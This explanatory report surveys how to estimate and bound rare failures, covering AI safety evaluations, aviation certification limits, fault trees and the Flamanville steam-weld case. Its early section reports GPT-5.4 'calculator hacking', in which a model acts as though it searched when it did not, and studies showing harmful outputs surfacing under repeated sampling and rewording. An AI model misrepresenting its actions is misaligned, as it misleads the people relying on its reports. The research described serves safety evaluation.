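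The researchers used 100 to 1,000 test queries from a mix of substances and Claude models to forecast the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output, the average error was a factor of about 20. That is useful for deciding where to look for problems but too rough for a risk budget. The experiments also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that deployment queries would resemble the test queries. People trying to misuse a model have a strong incentive to make their queries different.

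*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the individual probabilities with fewer samples. The researchers alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers common, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. For example, if 10 percent of the copy's answers are harmful and each is 10,000 times less likely in the original, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.0001, or one in 100,000. Sampling the original directly would take about 100,000 answers to find one harmful answer. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

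They also showed that testing one answer per query can understate the risk. One small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful queries when asked once. After 10,000 answers to each query, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For one query to another model, innocent-looking changes of wording raised the probability of harm from about one in a million to 0.19. A failure probability measured on one wording therefore shouldn't be used to add up the risk across millions of users who each phrase the question differently.

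In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the method predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. Its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

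The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. Williams and colleagues also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is less than 10 percent.

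### Being right every time

A language model's mistakes, like a robot's, can arise independently on each attempt or be shared by every copy. If a model gives a wrong answer one time in 20 because it chooses its words partly at random, asking again will usually help. But if it misreads a particular picture every time, every copy will make the same mistake for every user.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

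The drop is smaller than it would be if all 16 answers were independent. The third column below shows the score each model would get in that case. The fourth treats only the four variants as independent and uses each model's measured consistency when it answers the same question four times.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 right, if every answer is independent | All 16 right, if only the variants are independent | All 16 right, measured |
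| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 48.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 33.5% | 70.1% | 73.7% |

The fourth column is close to the measured scores, and the third is far off. Repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, but a failure on one variant is of little use for predicting the result on the next. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model got wrong on all six recorded tries, and half to questions it got wrong only sometimes. A majority vote over several tries could fix many of the questions missed only sometimes, but none of those missed every time.

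Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so their test contains more questions likely to cause errors than ordinary work does. These percentages therefore aren't error rates for everyday use, and the test is better evidence of how errors cluster than of how common they are.

Models from different companies also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers. Suppose a warehouse used two models from different companies to check camera images for people, and each missed someone in 3 percent of images. If the same images are difficult for both, they could miss the same person in as many as 3 percent of images, and the second model would then catch nobody the first had missed. Multiplying the two rates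 gives only 0.09 percent, but that calculation assumes the models' errors are independent.

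## How do engineers set limits for failures that must not happen?

Aviation regulators want any system failure that would probably destroy an airliner to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces this figure to Britain's work on Concorde in the 1960s. The British Civil Aviation Authority reached it in four steps:

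1. A severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. The authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions due to its systems. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures can put the aircraft in, such as having no hydraulic pressure.
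4. Dividing 10⁻⁷ equally among 100 conditions gave each one a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

At first the authority limited only the total. It added the last two steps because proving that the total was within the limit meant analysing every hazard, which was too much work.

This applies the union bound in reverse by dividing a total risk among the conditions, as the warehouse robot's designers divided a risk budget between its stopping distance and its lane position. If there are no more than 100 conditions and each is within its limit, the total can't exceed 10⁻⁷, however the conditions are related. But that total depends on the assumed 100. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, could have a total of 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the FAA's objectives for catastrophic conditions don't restrict how many there can be.

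The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. Its current limits depend on how bad the outcome would be.

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Distress and possibly injuries among passengers | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
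| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

These limits, like the decision threshold for the robot's shortcut, allow less doubt when an error would do more harm. Each step up in severity makes the limit a hundred times stricter.

### A fleet at the limit

Suppose a manufacturer sells 2,000 aircraft of one type and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 120 million hours. A catastrophic condition at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.12 times on average, and there is an 89 percent chance that it never occurs. If the aircraft has 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is 12. If the conditions occur independently, the chance that none ever occurs is about 1 in 160,000.

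The FAA describes a condition that meets the limit as "not anticipated to occur" in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. This is a fair description of any one of the 100 conditions, but it would almost certainly be wrong about at least one of them, much as in the preface paradox. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three times the limit as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹. If every condition were at 3 × 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet would be 36.

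The FAA replies that these figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. Manufacturers use them together with engineering judgement and designs that can survive failures, and the FAA has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. Real aircraft may also have fewer than 100 catastrophic conditions, most of them well below the limit. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a whole, but it gives little evidence about whether any particular condition meets 10⁻⁹. Even if the invented fleet flew all its 120 million hours without a given condition occurring, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate was below 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, 25 times the limit.

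### Assuming that a part will fail

The FAA doesn't let manufacturers rely on the numerical limit for single failures. They must assume that any one component can fail during a flight, however improbable that is, and design the aircraft so that the result isn't catastrophic. This rule applies even to a valve with a failure rate of 10⁻¹² per hour, so a manufacturer may not treat "this valve will work" as certain just because it is extremely probable.

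A similar rule for the warehouse robot would require its designers to show that nobody would get hurt if any one of the 200 constraints were false. An accident would then require at least two false constraints, so a single mistyped line couldn't cause one. If the errors are independent, the chance of two or more is about 0.017, compared with 0.18 for at least one. Checking the constraints one at a time wouldn't help if a bad measurement of the brakes had made all 200 false. But the FAA counts any set of failures that a manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure, so under a similar rule the design would also have to keep people safe with all 200 constraints false at once.

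As an exception, manufacturers generally don't have to combine a single failure with extremely remote weather or operating conditions. They may also exclude a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply wouldn't happen, but they may not use probabilistic methods to judge this. This restriction resembles Smith's view that a high probability is not enough to justify a belief. The manufacturer needs a physical reason why the part won't fail. Nuclear engineers use similar reasoning to exclude the failure of certain components.

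Even for combinations of failures, a calculation is usually not enough. The FAA says that a result below 10⁻⁹ doesn't show compliance if experience indicates that the failure can occur. Some of the inputs are also very rough. For example, the FAA lists two accepted figures for how often a flight needs its stall warning, 1 in 100 from older observations and 4 in a million from a later Dutch study. Switching from one to the other changes a calculated risk by a factor of 2,500.

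The FAA does allow manufacturers to treat one important kind of claim as certain. It considers it infeasible to calculate the probability that a flight crew will make a mistake. If specialists judge that the crew will recognise a warning and can respond without an excessive workload, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew responds successfully, with no allowance for a wrong response. Manufacturers are supposed to test this judgement, in a simulator if necessary, and to consider what would happen if the crew responded late. The 2024 guidance also follows an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document more clearly how quickly they assume pilots will respond.

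### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident that requires several failures. British nuclear engineers call it probabilistic safety analysis (PSA). *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains the method's two main diagrams. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a reactor losing power from the grid, and branches according to whether each safety function then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety function and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it, joining them with "and" and "or".

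Software uses these diagrams to find the minimal cut sets. Each is a combination of failures that together cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were removed. In ONR's example, a release of radioactive material requires the loss of grid power and the failure of both the main diesel generators and the backup generators.

In the earlier example of the robot at the loading door, the minimal cut sets are {brakes} and {gate, scanner}. With a 0.001 chance of failure for each part, the calculation is

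0.001 + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.001001.

Adding the probabilities of the cut sets is the union bound again, but multiplying probabilities within a cut set assumes the gate and the scanner fail independently. Without that assumption, Adams and Levine's weighted sum gave a limit of 0.002. The robot would reach that limit if the gate and scanner always failed together and never at the same time as the brakes.

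The FAA works through a larger example with seven cut sets and flights of 2.5 hours. In the first cut set, one part fails unnoticed at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Technicians check it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed can reach 0.004. A second part fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the chance of losing both is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The chances for all seven cut sets add up to about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, just under the limit for a catastrophic condition.

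The design still fails the FAA's requirements. Until recently, an aircraft could be certified under US rules even if a hidden failure and one further failure could together be catastrophic. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule that took effect that September, requires manufacturers to limit the likelihood of such combinations. They must first show that they can't practically design the combination out. Then the hidden failure must have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the second failure at most about a 10⁻⁵ chance of occurring per hour. Three of the seven cut sets break one of these limits.

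The extra limits make sense because a fleet's average risk can be low even when some of its aircraft are dangerous. If one aircraft in 250 has a hidden failure, most of the fleet is very safe, but a few aircraft may fly for hundreds of hours with only one part preventing a disaster.

### Adding up a whole site

Aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each failure condition, but Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, also sets targets for the total frequency of accidents at a site. For accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, it expects a new site's total to be at most 10⁻⁵ a year, with an objective of 10⁻⁷. It also advises designers to balance the risks so that no single class of accident contributes much more than a tenth of the total.

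An operator that meets a target still has a legal duty to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable, and ONR says that a low number from a PSA isn't enough on its own to show that none remains. The robot's designers could adopt the same policy. If they found a cheap way to check the aisle 4 limit, they would have to use it even if the total risk already met the target.

### Leaving out rare combinations

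A large fault tree has too many cut sets to list, so analysts often drop all those below a chosen probability, which is called truncation. This carries the same danger as ignoring tiny risks in each second of the robot's shift. If analysts drop 10,000 cut sets with a probability of 10⁻¹² each, they may leave out a total risk of 10⁻⁸. In an aircraft, that could be ten times the limit for the whole failure condition.

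The number can be much larger than ten thousand. In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* from 2007, a speaker told an advisory committee about a diagram with 37,000 nodes that represented about a billion cut sets. If analysts dropped a billion cut sets with a probability of 10⁻¹² each, the union bound on the total probability left out would be 0.001.

Analysts can check a cut-off by lowering it and calculating again. Suppose a cut-off of 10⁻¹¹ gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁸, and a cut-off of 10⁻¹³ gives 3 × 10⁻⁸. The first calculation missed a third of the risk found in the second, so the analysts should keep lowering the cut-off until the total barely changes. ONR's *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024) calls more generally for tests of how much the conclusions depend on the assumptions, data and methods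 of calculation. Truncation is sometimes unnecessary. The speaker in 2007 also described a researcher who had solved a very large model of the Leibstadt nuclear plant exactly, using a compact diagram that represents the cut sets without listing them.

Analysts screen initiating events earlier, when they decide which ones to include. ONR wants a PSA to include events as rare as 10⁻⁹ a year if the radiological consequences could be high. The aircraft limit is per hour, so these events are thousands of times rarer than an aircraft failure at that limit. Inspectors should check that analysts haven't used a deterministic cut-off to leave events out, and analysts who narrow the scope should justify why this wouldn't change the conclusions.

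ONR also warns operators against "salami-slicing", which means assessing a series of changes to a maintenance schedule one at a time when their combined effect might be unacceptable. Suppose an operator makes 50 changes that each raise the risk by 1 percent. Each change looks trivial, but if the increases compound, together they raise the risk by about 64 percent.

Cut-offs can also hide the benefit of a safety improvement. To allow for failures they can't foresee, some analysts assume that no system can be more reliable than a fixed limit. This is cautious, but adding another pump may then make no difference to the calculated risk, because the assumption rules out any improvement beyond the limit. ONR says that operators may not use such a limit as a reason to reject the pump.

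### Two channels with one cause

Suppose a safety system has two identical channels, either of which can do the job, and each has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Now suppose that 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other. The chance of losing both is then

(0.05 × 10⁻⁵) + (0.95 × 10⁻⁵)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷,

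which is about 5,000 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the common-cause failures. A third channel wouldn't help if the same causes disabled it as well.

| Identical channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |

To get two channels below 10⁻⁹, engineers would have to reduce the shared portion of failures from 5 percent to about 0.009 percent, or one failure in 11,000. To prove this with 95 percent confidence from failure records alone, they would need about 33,000 recorded failures, none of them shared. Few safety systems fail often enough to provide such a record.

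The 5 percent stands for causes that the analysts haven't identified. If both channels use the same power supply, the analysts can include the supply in the fault tree as a component, and its failure will appear as its own cut set. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, therefore defines common-cause failures as dependent failures whose causes are not explicitly in the model. It recommends building the model first and then looking for groups of components that might fail together.

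The FAA relies on three kinds of investigation to find shared causes of failure. The first covers everything installed in the same part of the aircraft, where a leak or maintenance error could affect several systems. The second covers outside events such as fire, lightning, a bird strike or a burst tyre. The third covers mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could recur in every channel. None of these produces a precise number, but they can lead to useful changes, such as routing two cables through different parts of the fuselage. For the robot, engineers would check whether its scanner and gate sensor share a battery, or whether the same technician calibrates both.

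### Identical software in every channel

Hardware channels can wear out at different times, but identical programs contain the same mistakes from the start. A review for ONR found that nuclear analysts usually assume a software fault will disable every channel that runs the program. The reason, according to British guidance, is that a mistake in a program causes a failure only when certain inputs trigger it, and redundant channels may all receive the same inputs at the same time.

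Suppose a channel has a 0.001 chance of hardware failure and a 0.001 chance of software failure, for a total of 0.002. If 5 percent of hardware failures and all software failures affect every channel at once, adding a second channel reduces the chance of losing the function only to about 0.00105, and a third would hardly reduce it further.

The assumption that every software failure is shared may be too pessimistic. Participants in the review cited many real cases in which one software-based channel failed while the others kept working. The review suggested that analysts might sometimes assume a lower proportion of shared failures for simple devices, but that in most cases they should keep the assumption and try to estimate the probability of a software failure more realistically.

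That is difficult because there is no accepted way to estimate it. ONR's specialists are likely to question any figure more precise than a power of ten (such as 0.01 or 0.001). One inspector said nobody can know a system's actual reliability until it is operating. Operators often use cautious figures for software and best estimates for everything else, which can make software dominate the results and hide other weaknesses. Several participants favoured running the model with both best estimates and cautious figures. If the two runs lead to different decisions, the operator knows the decision depends on a number nobody can measure well.

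In aviation, developers follow a strict process for specifying, writing and testing software, but they don't assign the software a failure rate, so it adds nothing to the calculated risk of a failure condition. Aviation specialists consulted for the review said that since 1992 no certified jet airliner had been destroyed because its software failed to meet its requirements. They added that in some accidents, including those of the Boeing 737 MAX, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

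British nuclear guidance recommends using different programs in different channels, as the software equivalent of redundant hardware. The aviation specialists considered this unsuitable as protection against software failures. Using different programs can help against programming errors if the programmers make different mistakes, but two teams that correctly follow the same unsafe requirement will both produce unsafe software.

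## What happens when an excluded failure can no longer be excluded?

If a reactor's pressure vessel burst, there would be no second vessel to hold the water that cools the fuel. Aviation's single-failure rule would require the designers to show that the plant could survive this. Nuclear regulators sometimes let designers leave such a failure out of the safety analysis if they provide much stronger evidence than usual that it won't happen. The designers then treat "this vessel will not burst" as certain rather than very probable, but they do so openly and under conditions the regulator sets.

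### Earning the right to ignore a failure

British engineers call this kind of claim "incredibility of failure". *The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) presents the findings of TAGSI, a British advisory group. It puts the threshold for an incredible failure at 10⁻⁷ a year, a hundred times lower than the rate of about 10⁻⁵ demonstrated for conventional pressure vessels. Counting failures could not close that gap, because showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million vessel-years without a failure, or 30,000 years for a thousand vessels.

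The group recommends building the case from several "legs", each a conceptually different argument. For example, one leg might be the argument that the manufacturer left no serious cracks in the steel, and another that inspectors would find a growing crack in time. Assessors use only the information in each leg to estimate the chance that it fails, then combine the estimates. In one method, they give each leg a score, called its "Worth", and add up the scores. A total above seven corresponds to a failure frequency below 10⁻⁷ a year.

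Each point of Worth therefore represents a factor of ten, and adding points means multiplying probabilities. This assumes that the legs are independent. Suppose two legs worth 3.5 and 4 both rely on the same tests of the steel. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the tests are wrong in a way that makes both legs fail, the legs together are worth at most 3, not 7.5. Britain's nuclear regulator tells its inspectors to look for this kind of shared weakness.

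ONR's *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024) lists 16 kinds of evidence for safety cases that exclude a failure, including proven materials, tests of the welds, inspections before and during service, and a procedure for responding to deviations. The aim is that no single shortcoming could cause the failure. ONR doesn't encourage such cases, and it warns operators not to use them to save the time needed to study the consequences. An operator should exclude a failure only if the consequences would be unacceptable or the operator can't show that they would be acceptable.

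ONR also limits how much reliability an operator can plausibly claim. It wouldn't believe a failure rate much below 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ a year for a vessel, or 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year for a pipe weld. Even rates this low can add up. If a steam system has 66 welds, each with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ a year, the union bound allows a total of up to 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is above TAGSI's threshold for a single incredible failure.

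The IAEA, which publishes international safety standards for nuclear plants, applies the term "practical elimination" to accidents that could release a large amount of radioactive material, or release it too early for measures outside the plant to work. Designers should preferably show that such an accident is physically impossible, without relying on operators or active equipment. Otherwise they must show, with a high level of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. A low calculated probability isn't enough. If designers use probabilities, the IAEA wants them to add up the probabilities of all the accidents they have eliminated and compare the total with any target for such releases.

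Practical elimination doesn't remove the need for emergency planning. As in Bratman's account of acceptance, what people can take for granted depends on the context. Designers may assume that the vessel won't burst when they design the containment building, but the emergency services can't assume this when they plan an evacuation.

The French version is "break preclusion". ASN, then France's nuclear regulator, normally expected three levels of defence for pressure equipment: good design and manufacture, inspection, and measures to limit the consequences of a break. Under break preclusion, the operator strengthens the evidence that a break won't happen and leaves out the third level. Reactor vessels have to be treated this way because engineers have no practical means of limiting the consequences if one breaks. But the electricity company EDF chose the approach for the main steam pipes of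 its new EPR reactor at Flamanville in Normandy. WISE-Paris (2019), a nuclear information group critical of the project, reported that EDF applied it to a much longer stretch of pipe than on its existing reactors.

### The steam pipes at Flamanville

Four main steam lines carry steam from the reactor's steam generators to the turbine. Each passes through the two walls of the containment building and has two welds in the space between them. These eight "penetration welds" are very hard to reach once the pipes are in place.

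EDF and its manufacturer, Framatome, proposed stricter requirements for the welds than the usual French manufacturing code, including higher toughness (the ability to absorb energy from an impact). ASN accepted the approach in 2007, and the government wrote it into the decree authorising the reactor. But ASN's *Deviations affecting the welds on the main steam lines* (2019), a technical notice, reports that Framatome never passed the stricter requirements on to the supplier that made the pipes. The supplier followed the usual code. According to OPECST (2019), the French parliament's office for science and technology, a factory in Nancy made the eight penetration welds between 2012 and 2014.

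Measuring a weld's toughness directly destroys the weld, so engineers have to infer toughness from other evidence. They choose a suitable filler metal and test it, try out the welding procedure in advance, make sample welds under the same conditions and break those, and scan the finished welds for flaws. ASN found problems at almost every stage. The filler metal was unsuitable, errors in its acceptance tests made its properties look better than they were, and the supplier made the sample welds late and under unrepresentative conditions. A French Senate report found that 40 percent of the 66 welds on the main steam pipes had manufacturing defects that the final checks had missed.

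EDF reported the first deviations to ASN in November 2017. In December 2018 it proposed leaving the eight penetration welds as they were and using further tests to show that a break was still highly improbable. Tests on sample welds and full-size replicas instead found toughness below the stricter requirements and, in some cases, below those of the ordinary code. The results varied widely, and aging was making the metal more brittle than the designers had assumed, for reasons nobody could satisfactorily explain.

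In April 2019, ASN's expert committee concluded that the number and nature of the deviations were major obstacles to applying break preclusion. ASN decided it could no longer consider a break highly improbable. Break preclusion depended on confidence that the welds' actual properties were known, and ASN had lost that confidence. This didn't mean that the welds were likely to break.

### EDF's case for waiting

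On 7 June 2019, EDF proposed starting the reactor first, which it hoped to do in 2020, and repairing the welds in 2024. It argued that the welds were strong enough for the plant to operate in complete safety and that repairing them would be a major challenge. EDF had also considered giving up break preclusion but concluded this wasn't technically possible. It offered to study the effects of a break by adapting the usual rules.

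ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor* (2019), a 19 June letter to EDF's chairman, rejects this plan. EDF hadn't explained why the years before the repair would be safer than later ones, for instance because of lower loads on the pipes. Its safety argument for those years still relied on a break being highly improbable, a claim ASN had just stopped accepting. Without that claim, EDF would have to show that the plant could cope with a break.

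This was difficult because nobody had studied a break in the penetration welds. According to ASN's technical notice, escaping steam and violent movements of the pipe could damage nearby equipment and buildings, and a pressure wave could strike the inside of the steam generators. The break would also cool the water in the reactor, which could speed up the nuclear reaction and damage the fuel.

EDF wanted to assume that the steam valve on the neighbouring generator would still close, but ASN thought a break would probably damage it. The space between the walls is full of pipes and cables, and engineers would have had to develop new methods to model steam spreading through it. Even if the studies succeeded, they might not have been faster than the repair. The government would also have had to change the 2007 decree before ASN could allow the reactor to start. ASN therefore kept repair before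 start-up as its "baseline solution".

A rare failure is unlikely to happen within four years, so EDF's proposal was not obviously reckless. But applying the decision threshold requires both a probability and a loss, and EDF no longer had a reliable figure for either. If each of the eight welds had a 10⁻⁸ chance of breaking per year, the chance of a break within four years would be at most 3.2 in 10 million. If the rate was 10⁻⁵, as for conventional pressure vessels, the chance could be as high as 3.2 in 10,000. Even that might be acceptable if the plant could contain the break, but not if the break could damage the fuel. No study had established which was the case.

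### The repair and the start-up

EDF decided to use remote-controlled robots inside the pipes. In its October 2019 press release *Flamanville EPR*, EDF raised its construction cost estimate by €1.5 billion, to €12.4 billion in 2015 euros, and postponed fuel loading to the end of 2022. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*, ASN approved the method in March 2021, the robots repaired all eight welds that year, and EDF completed the heat treatment and final inspections in late 2022. ASN found that the repaired welds met the break preclusion requirements, so EDF could keep its original safety argument.

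EDF's *La centrale nucléaire de Flamanville* (2026) dates the reactor's first chain reaction to 3 September 2024, grid connection to 21 December 2024 and first operation at full power to 14 December 2025. The reactor thus started in the same year that EDF had wanted to repair the welds. The delay also had other causes. For example, EDF had to fix filters that could clog in the emergency cooling system. *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by France's state auditor, the Cour des comptes, puts the total construction cost at about €23.7 billion in 2023 euros, including interest during construction. The eight welds account for only a small part of that cost.

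### Recording what a claim depends on

The claim that the steam pipes won't break depended on many earlier steps, though it looks like a simple fact. One of those steps was Framatome sending the right requirements to its supplier. Later work, including the accident studies and the decree, relied on the claim, so EDF would have had to redo much of that work once ASN withdrew the claim. ASN could quickly identify what was missing because EDF had declared the exclusion openly. The original mistake was harder to see, and at least three years passed between the last of the eight welds and EDF's first report.

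Computer scientists have developed programs called truth maintenance systems to keep track of such dependencies. They store each conclusion together with the reasons for it. The warehouse robot's designers could keep a record like this:

| Claim | Reasons |
| --- | --- |
| A. A locked gate keeps people out of aisle 7 until 6 a.m. | Inspection of the lock |
| B. The robot can stop within 2 metres | Test stops |
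| C. Aisle 7 is empty before 6 a.m. | A |
| D. The robot may drive at full speed in aisle 7 before 6 a.m. | B and C |
| E. Aisle 7 doesn't need a guard rail | C |

If the lock breaks, the program withdraws A, then C, and then D and E, but it keeps B. If the designers had a separate reason for C, such as a second locked door, the program would keep C, D and E. A planner that stores only "true" beside each claim cannot trace the decision about the guard rail back to the lock.

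These records also offer a way around the problem behind Cromwell's rule, because a program can delete a claim when the reason for it no longer holds, even if the claim was stored as certain. Someone still has to notice that the reason no longer holds. At Flamanville, a perfect record would have helped only if someone had checked the entry "the supplier has the stricter requirements".

It is harder to decide what to withdraw when the evidence shows only that something is wrong. Suppose a camera records someone in aisle 7 at 5 a.m. The lock may have failed, someone may have copied a key, or the camera's clock may be wrong. Logicians who study belief revision commonly recommend giving up as little as possible, starting with the beliefs that matter least to the rest. This is sensible for preserving knowledge, but it could be dangerous for a robot, because the claims that support the most other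 beliefs are also the ones whose failure could do the most harm. The robot should not rely on any of the suspect claims until someone finds the cause.

Regulators already require parts of such a record. The IAEA wants a plant's safety report to contain or refer to every element of the argument for practical elimination, including how the designers identified the accidents. In ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of the Structural Integrity* (2014), an inspector reviewing a Hitachi-GE reactor design checked that the company would identify every component whose failure it wanted to discount and develop a suitable way to justify each exclusion. ONR's 16 kinds of evidence also include monitoring the plant in service and regularly checking that it still operates within the assumptions of its safety case. For the robot, this would mean testing the lock every week as well as before the designers accept the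 claim.

### Giving a claim an expiry date

Regulators can also accept a claim for a limited time. In 2014, the manufacturer of Flamanville's reactor vessel reported that the steel in the vessel's removable head and bottom had an abnormal composition, which could make it less resistant to cracks. ASN accepted the vessel in 2018 on condition that the steel underwent ageing tests and special inspections during operation. It couldn't confirm that the inspections were possible for the head, so it allowed EDF to use it only until the end of 2024.

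At that time, EDF expected to start the reactor in autumn 2019, which would have given the head about five years of use. After further delays, the limit would have forced EDF to stop the reactor within months of starting it. In an information notice, ASN (2023) moved the limit to the first refuelling outage, since the head would still be in use for less time than ASN had envisaged in 2018. It added that another significant delay would require EDF to reconsider replacing the head before start-up. Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026) reported in September 2026, about two years after the first chain reaction, that the reactor was about to shut down for almost a year and that the work would include replacing the head.

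A limit on years of operation would have suited this problem better than a calendar date, because the head was not in normal operation while the reactor was unfinished. But the date did force ASN to re-examine the claim. The robot's designers could use both, for instance by letting the aisle 4 limit expire after 10,000 trips or one year, whichever comes first.

### Keeping a fallback

Withdrawing a claim is much easier if the designers have already studied what would happen if it were false. Another problem at Flamanville shows the difference. ASN's *EPR Reactor* (2023) describes three nozzles on the reactor's main cooling circuit that were too wide for the existing safety studies to cover a break in them. EDF proposed fitting a collar around each nozzle to limit the size of any break. The existing studies of smaller breaks would then apply, so EDF wouldn't need a new safety approach. ASN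 accepted this in principle, provided that EDF showed that the collars would work and inspected the welds during operation.

Whenever the designers withdraw the claim that aisle 7 is empty, the robot could fall back to driving at walking pace. The designers would have to show in advance that this speed is safe with people around. If the record contains only an instruction to stop relying on the claim, it doesn't specify what the robot should do when it is already halfway down the aisle.

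Excluding a failure is appealing partly because it avoids the cost of fallbacks. Suppose EDF had estimated in 2007 a 5 percent chance that it would later have to withdraw break preclusion for the penetration welds. Counting only the €1.5 billion cost increase from 2019, the expected cost of withdrawal would have been €75 million. Spending up to that much on studies and protective equipment would have been worthwhile if they could have made the repair unnecessary. The true figure would be higher, because this estimate leaves out the electricity that EDF couldn't sell during the delay.

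EDF is using a partial fallback in its next design, the EPR2. It is keeping break preclusion for the main pipes, with changes to materials, manufacturing and inspection, but it also plans to add separating walls, restraints to stop a broken pipe from whipping, and vents for escaping steam. ASN asked for more justification of break preclusion in 2019 and accepted the approach with these additions in 2021. If a weld on an EPR2 turns out to be defective, the building will at least have been designed with a break in mind. EDF will still need to show how well these measures would work if it wants to rely on them. It has time to do so, because it doesn't expect to start the first EPR2, at Penly in Normandy, until 2038.

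## How should a safety argument count the chance that it is itself wrong?

At Flamanville, ASN could point to specific faults in the evidence for the steam pipes. More often nobody has found a fault, and the designers still have to allow for the chance that there is one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to do this. Let X be a catastrophe and let A be the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

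P(X) = P(X given A) P(A) + P(X given not A) P(not A).

A report that puts a risk at one in a billion supplies only P(X given A). Suppose the report looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand if there is such a flaw. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶,

which is about a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the original calculation would hardly help. If the analysts lowered 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², the total would still be about 10⁻⁶.

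The bound for a PAC certificate, δ + (1 − δ)ε, has the same form, with failure treated as certain if the certificate is wrong. But δ covers only unlucky data, so it leaves out other errors included in "not A", such as a mistyped list or a bad simulator.

Ord and colleagues argue that if a report puts a risk at one in a billion, a flaw in it probably means that the real risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. If the report puts the risk at 10 percent, a flaw could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower, but the correction would then be too small to matter.

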